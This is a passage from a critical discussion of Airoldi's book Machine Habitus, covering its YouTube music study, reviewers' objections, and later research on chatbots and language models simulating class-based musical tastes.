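This example fits badly with the definition of machine habitus. Rödl says reconfiguration can happen when a company updates the goals or assumptions behind its system. But goals are part of the design, and the definition covers only what a system acquires from data. The process with the greatest effect on power may therefore start outside machine habitus. The table also has no obvious place for users who act together to change a platform's output, like the Italian pop fans who pushed their idols up Twitter's list of trends.

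Airoldi calls the scenarios in the table "static approximations of ever-flowing bundles of practice". People and systems keep changing, and one person deals with many systems at once, so she might be in a filter bubble on one platform while another widens her taste.

### Taste boundaries on YouTube

Airoldi's 2021 article on YouTube, *The techno-social reproduction of taste boundaries on digital platforms*, comes closest to testing the theory. It addresses a claim that goes back to the American sociologist Paul DiMaggio, who wrote in 1987 that the boundaries between genres were weakening in much of the West. Later authors expected the internet to speed this up by giving everyone cheap access to everything.

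Airoldi started from 17,734 music videos that 8,478 Italian accounts had uploaded, with more than 2.1 million comments beneath them. The network he built from YouTube's recommendations had 70,520 links.

These links mostly stayed within a genre, but how much that means depends on how many would have done so by chance. Contemporary Italian pop made up 44% of the source videos, classic Italian pop rock 38% and Italian hip-hop 9.4%. If links had ignored genre and the recommended videos had the same mix, about 35% of links would have joined two videos of the same genre (0.44² + 0.38² + 0.094² ≈ 0.35). Only 9.4% of the links from hip-hop videos would have led to other hip-hop videos. A hip-hop cluster is therefore much stronger evidence of a boundary than a pop cluster of the same density.

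Judging by the data, the evidence on users seems to come from the comments. If so, it probably exaggerates their loyalty to particular genres, because people who comment on a video are likely to be keener fans than those who play it in the background.

Normalization fits the study best of the four processes, because related videos in 2015 reflected the combined behaviour of many viewers. The boundaries Airoldi found are symbolic. Comments under a video don't record anyone's education or income, so they cannot show that hip-hop fans and pop fans differ in class or that the recommendations disadvantaged either group. In *The nested relationality of perceived legitimacy*, Airoldi (2024) returned to YouTube music to map hierarchies of taste, which brings the work closer to Bourdieu's original concern with rank.

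### Where the power lies

The last chapter, "Techno-Social Reproduction", is named after Airoldi's term for how people and machines together continue existing social patterns and inequalities. He presents it as an extension of "the good old circle of socio-cultural reproduction", which Bourdieu thought worked mainly through family and school. Schools reward children who arrive with the right accent and a house full of books, then certify that advantage as merit. Platforms can play a similar part if people mistake their output for neutral calculation. Airoldi makes this connection in his 2023 essay, where he argues that optimistic talk about the objectivity of automated decisions helps to legitimize them.

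Airoldi argues that the power over people's digital lives lies ultimately in "the hierarchical culture sedimented within" the code and elsewhere, not in the code itself. If a streaming company published its recommender's full code, a musician could find out how the system learns but not whether it would recommend her song, because that depends on what the system has learned from other people's listening.

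But "culture" includes both the goals of platform owners and the habits of trainers, and different people can change each. A company's board could decide next week to stop rewarding long listening, but it could not abolish the association between rap and young men. Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that the extraction of data for profit lies behind most of the problems with algorithms. If so, much of the power belongs to identifiable companies, and calling it culture makes that harder to see.

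### What sociologists should follow

Airoldi proposes four directions for research, each following a different subject. For example, they would address different parts of the question of why Marta hears so little jazz.

- Following the creators means studying the people who build a system, through interviews or time spent in their offices. They may have designed it to favour songs that nobody skips in the first thirty seconds, which would count against slow introductions.
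- Following the users would establish what Marta does with the suggestions and how she thinks they arise. She may skip jazz on purpose to keep it off her list, or simply because it comes on while she is running.
- Following the medium means examining the platform, including what it records and what its interface allows. If there is no button for "not now", the system cannot distinguish a bad moment from a dislike.
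- Following the algorithm means collecting its outputs and looking for patterns, as Airoldi and colleagues did in the 2016 YouTube study that used the phrase as its title. A researcher could set up accounts that differ only in their first ten songs and count how often each one receives jazz.

Any one of these could give a plausible answer that the others would overturn. Airoldi considers digital methods especially important because the systems both learn from digital traces and produce them. He still wants researchers to use interviews and other traditional methods to study the people behind the machines. He also told Rannisto and Tikka that algorithmic models are probably more transparent than human beings, and that researchers can now interview conversational systems or have them fill in questionnaires. Models may be more transparent than people when a researcher can open and test them,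 but companies keep most commercial systems closed.

### The "ignorant" machine

The book closes by proposing that machine learning systems be designed to be "ignorant". Rödl explains this as building them for exchange between equals, like that between people, instead of making them opaque and all-knowing. IAQOS, the neighbourhood program from the opening pages, is an obvious model, since residents knew they were teaching it. An ignorant recommender might let Marta say what she wants to hear, see what it has recorded about her, and correct it. Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that artists, activists and researchers have shown that such alternatives are possible and fairly easy to build.

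They would be harder to sell, because platforms earn money by predicting what people will do. The proposal also fits poorly with the rest of the theory, because it reduces information asymmetry but does nothing about the culture in the training data, where Airoldi locates the power. A recommender with little data about Marta has to rely more on what most listeners like, unless she provides a good deal of information herself. It might then offer nearly everyone the same popular songs. In the terms of the fourth chapter, that would replace differentiation with normalization, which Airoldi ranks as the more powerful.

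## What reviewers said and how the idea has been used since

Academic reviewers received *Machine Habitus* well. Rödl and Cavalcante Silva each reviewed it in 2022 for journals of science and technology studies. Schrape (2022), in *Algorithmische Strukturen in der alltäglichen Lebenswelt*, discussed it with four other books for German sociologists, and Barbeta Viñas reviewed it in 2023. All four recommend it at least partly as an introduction, but they have doubts about how much it adds and what it leaves out. The cover endorsements, which publishers choose to sell books, contain no such doubts. The sociologists David Beer and Simon Egbert call it "an agenda-setting text" and "essential reading", respectively.

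### An old point for some readers

Rödl expects readers from science and technology studies to find parts of the book redundant. The sociologist Steve Woolgar called for a sociology of machines as early as 1985. Airoldi admits to restating the obvious and says he does so to cross disciplinary borders.

Airoldi gave Rannisto and Tikka a fuller answer in 2023. He credits science and technology studies with pioneering ideas, but thinks its researchers have mostly analysed local technical practices and particular relations between people and machines, and have seldom asked what regularities emerge across a whole society. Most empirical studies on that scale come from computer scientists, who in his view lack sociological theory. The gap he describes seems real, but his book addresses it more with concepts than with findings, since his own large-scale evidence comes from music on YouTube.

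### Whether the argument needs Bourdieu

Schrape finds the references to habitus often metaphorical and sometimes forced. He thinks Airoldi's account of how algorithms affect people would work just as well without them. But he also thinks they hold the book together and show that current questions about digital technology resemble old sociological ones.

He is right about the typology of interactions, which a psychologist who had never read Bourdieu could have drawn up. The concept matters more in Airoldi's account of how systems learn, because it gives researchers a reason to ask about the annotators' social background, a question the phrase "biased data" doesn't suggest by itself.

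Airoldi himself makes a modest claim for machine habitus. He told Rannisto and Tikka that it can serve as a useful heuristic, a familiar idea that helps sociologists include learning systems in their research. A heuristic can be metaphorical and still be useful if it leads researchers to findings they would otherwise have missed.

### Whether habitus can change

Cavalcante Silva raises a common complaint about Bourdieu, that habitus resembles a "print" with little possibility of change. He thinks Airoldi acknowledges that the concept has limits but discusses its critics only briefly.

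When Rannisto and Tikka asked about determinism, Airoldi replied that it depends on which of Bourdieu's books one reads. *Outline of a Theory of Practice* leaves room for improvisation, whereas in *Distinction* nobody seems able to escape the logic of class. He thinks the study of machines risks adding technological determinism to social determinism. To counter both, he cites Lahire's work on how dispositions change and argues that people's ties to one another help them resist an algorithm's suggestions. Barbeta Viñas finds that the book already draws on Lahire and rejects strict determinism, so the criticism seems somewhat overstated.

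According to Schrape, Airoldi holds that a system overcomes its early imprint much less easily than a person does, because its purpose is part of an architecture that is hard to revise. This is true of what the system can do by itself, but its owner can still change its goal and retrain it. Lahire's theory is about change through experience, so it is of little use for explaining changes that a company imposes from outside.

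### Entanglement

Cavalcante Silva also objects that Airoldi never explains "entanglement", a word he takes from science and technology studies. In that field, it can mean that people and machines are not separate to begin with. Airoldi uses it alongside terms such as "sociotechnical order" without showing how they fit together, and Cavalcante Silva finds the same looseness in some of the research Airoldi borrows from. In the 2023 interview, Airoldi still described human and artificial actors as intertwined without defining the term.

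The strong meaning would be a problem for his theory because the table of interactions compares the information the user has with the information the system has, which requires the two to be separate. Barbeta Viñas describes a weaker version, in which the person brings an embodied history to each encounter and the machine brings encoded dispositions. The theory probably requires only that these two histories influence each other.

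### Too much music

Rödl notes that the later examples lean towards taste and cultural consumption and that readers from other fields must work out for themselves how the ideas apply, though he found the effort rewarding. Barbeta Viñas objects that work and political participation get little space although they matter just as much. Airoldi doesn't dispute the imbalance. He told Watson, in a conversation for the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, that he writes so much about platforms and recommenders because he knows them best. He added that people also produce data when they walk down a street with a phone or enter a shop.

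The imbalance affects the theory as well as the examples. When a listener skips a song, the system learns from it. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program usually never interacts with it and may not know that the employer has one. She isn't a user, so none of the four types of interaction describes her, and any feedback the program receives comes from the employer.

Barbeta Viñas also thinks that a value-neutral approach kept Airoldi from a deeper critique. Airoldi sees the problem as lying in the technology's uses and goals, but discusses this explicitly only at the end. He was blunter with Watson, saying that the current uses of these tools are often unacceptable and that people should criticize them more openly.

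### Affordances

Affordances are what a platform's design lets people do. Rödl, who is interested in how design shapes people's everyday lives, finds little about them in the book and points out that the word is missing from the index. Cavalcante Silva credits Airoldi with discussing affordances, but means what a platform allows a learning system to do.

Both can therefore be right, but the omission matters because buttons determine which reactions can reach a system. If a platform has a "like" button and no "dislike" button, its data will contain plenty of approval and hardly any explicit disapproval, whatever its users feel. Schrape's related complaint is that Airoldi should have drawn much more on research into technology and innovation, which has studied in detail how technical and social structures shape each other.

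### Language models

*Machine Habitus* came out about a year before ChatGPT and treats text and image generators only in outline. Airoldi told Rannisto and Tikka that these generators add nothing new to the idea of machine habitus or its mechanisms. He considers it sociologically unimportant whether a machine can write a complicated text, so he can compare a language model to a spam filter. In his view, the newer systems mainly make the culture in machines easier to notice.

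Yet a chatbot is harder to fit into Bourdieu's theory than a spam filter. A person's habitus comes from a particular position in society, but a chatbot will speak as a professor in one conversation and as a hairdresser in the next. Chatbots also go through fine-tuning, a further stage of training in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. *Autocompleting inequality*, a study of developers' documentation, argues that fine-tuning uses human judgement to reshape how algorithms reproduce inequality, and that commercial aims are the main influence on it. The people who judge the answers are trainers in Airoldi's sense, but besides passing on their own habits, they help a company suppress habits the model has already learned.

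Bourdieu's idea of a linguistic market may describe this stage better. He held that people adjust their speech to settings in which some ways of talking earn more respect than others. Echániz Jiménez (2025), in *Artificial Linguistic Habitus*, applies this idea to models such as ChatGPT and argues that they acquire a way of speaking that makes people more likely to accept their output.

### Interviews with chatbots

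In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) looked for habitus in chatbots' output. They interviewed ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, a companionship app, 39 times in total, after asking each to play someone with a particular kind of job. The roles were highly skilled professionals, blue-collar workers, humanities professors, computer scientists, construction workers and hairdressers. The characters' tastes and lifestyles followed regular class patterns, which also depended partly on the chatbots' design. Earlier research on bias in AI had paid much more attention to gender and race than to class.

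However, role-play is limited evidence of a habitus. Even if a novelist from a family of lawyers writes a convincing bricklayer, the character's tastes mostly reflect what the novelist believes about bricklayers. The interviews likewise show how chatbots portray social classes, but not whether real hairdressers have the tastes attributed to them or how a chatbot behaves without an assigned role.

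The sample is also small. If Rama and Airoldi spread the interviews evenly, each chatbot played each role about twice. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, point out that a single model can give different results when a researcher repeats a task. A better test might leave out the role and have many people ask for the same advice, such as what to buy as a birthday present, in wording that hints at different social backgrounds. Differences in the advice would show how the chatbot treats people of different classes.

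### Simulated music fans

*Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated tastes with real ones. The real ones came from 9,249 respondents to a 2012 US survey on the arts, who had said whether they liked each of 17 musical genres. For each respondent, the researchers told three language models to imagine being a person of the same age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and type of residence in 2012, and then asked about the same genres. GPT-4.1 completed the questionnaire 30 times per respondent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 did so 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 sets of simulated answers. All three models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

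| | Survey respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the 17 genres liked | 24% | 40–46% |
| Share who like gospel | 26% | 76–89% |
| Women's lead over men in liking Broadway musicals | 11 points | 56 points |
| Increase in liking classical music when income doubles | 0.4 points | 7 points |
| Strength of association between blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Strength of association between hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |

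The ranges in the first two rows cover the three models, and the other rows combine them. The figures for women and income compare people who are otherwise alike. They follow from the coefficients Ma and colleagues report, assuming income is on the usual natural-log scale.

The models distorted the link between class and taste. Income had almost no connection with liking classical music, jazz or opera among the real respondents, but higher income was associated with liking these genres in the simulated answers. The models shifted the effect of income upwards for 11 of the 17 genres. Ma and colleagues compare the result to the hierarchy of high and low culture in the mid-twentieth century.

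Income is only one part of class, though. The university teachers in Bourdieu's surveys, who liked Bach, stood out more for their education than their wealth. Ma and colleagues hold education constant and don't report education's separate effect on each taste. So their figures show that income by itself hardly mattered to these tastes in 2012, but they don't show that class had stopped mattering.

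The models also failed to reproduce which tastes go together. The last two rows of the table measure this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Across all 136 pairs of genres, the human and simulated values correlated at only 0.06. Their averages were nearly the same, 0.26 and 0.25, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have missed the problem.

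Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so the 0.61 for hip-hop and bluegrass doesn't show whether simulated fans of one genre liked or avoided the other. They probably avoided it, because white respondents in the survey were somewhat more likely than others to enjoy bluegrass and somewhat less likely to enjoy hip-hop, and the models greatly exaggerated both differences.

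### Whether stereotypes support the theory

Ma and colleagues cite Bourdieu but not Airoldi, so any lesson for machine habitus has to be inferred from their results. The models seem to meet the definition easily, since their answers lean in consistent directions that probably no programmer specified. But Airoldi also claims that machines reproduce the structural order of the society they learn from, and these models mostly failed to do so, at least when answering as survey respondents.

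Ma and colleagues suggest an explanation that would narrow Airoldi's claim without refuting it. People often write that opera is for the elite and hip-hop for the young, but they seldom publish a full list of what they enjoy. A model trained on text may therefore learn what people say about taste much better than what they listen to. YouTube's recommender learned from viewing behaviour, and its links mostly stayed within genres, as did most users. If the explanation is correct, the kind of data a system learns from matters a great deal, and Airoldi was too quick to group language models with spam filters. "Habitus" would also be a less fitting word for language models, because Bourdieu used it above all for a practical sense that people cannot put into words.

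They also suggest that the models give favorable answers about too many genres because fine-tuning rewards agreeable answers. This would fit the idea of a linguistic market, and it would mean that the company instilled the tendency after the model had learned from its original texts. The study cannot separate the two explanations, but a researcher could by giving a model the same questionnaire before and after fine-tuning.

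The theory may explain too much. If both an accurate copy of society and a caricature confirm it, no result could count against it. To be testable, it would have to predict which data lead to which distortions. For instance, a model trained on listening records should reproduce the survey's pairs of tastes better than one trained on text.

Stereotypes could still have the kind of social effect Airoldi describes. Ma and colleagues note that market research companies already offer panels of simulated respondents. A concert hall that relied on such a panel might advertise classical music mainly to high earners, and its audience might gradually match the prediction. The machine would then have helped revive a boundary that had weakened, which is closer to transformation than reproduction.

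### The book in the sociology of AI

In their August 2026 review of social research on generative AI, Solaroli and Garzonio organize the literature around AI as agency, communication and memory. Under communication, they present *Machine Habitus* as the basis for the chatbot interviews, after a longer treatment of Elena Esposito's work on algorithms as communication partners. They return to the book when they discuss bias, and call habitus a "convincing metaphor" for how models acquire a way of seeing the world from their data. Like Airoldi, they think researchers who study only bias will miss the social structures behind it.

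Airoldi's first chapter argues that learning machines are social agents, but Solaroli and Garzonio don't cite the book when they discuss agency. They rely on other work, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi's definition of a specifically artificial agency. They see more promise in another of Bourdieu's concepts, the field. Studies of the organizations and institutions that adopt AI are still rare, but a few researchers have begun to examine them using field theory.
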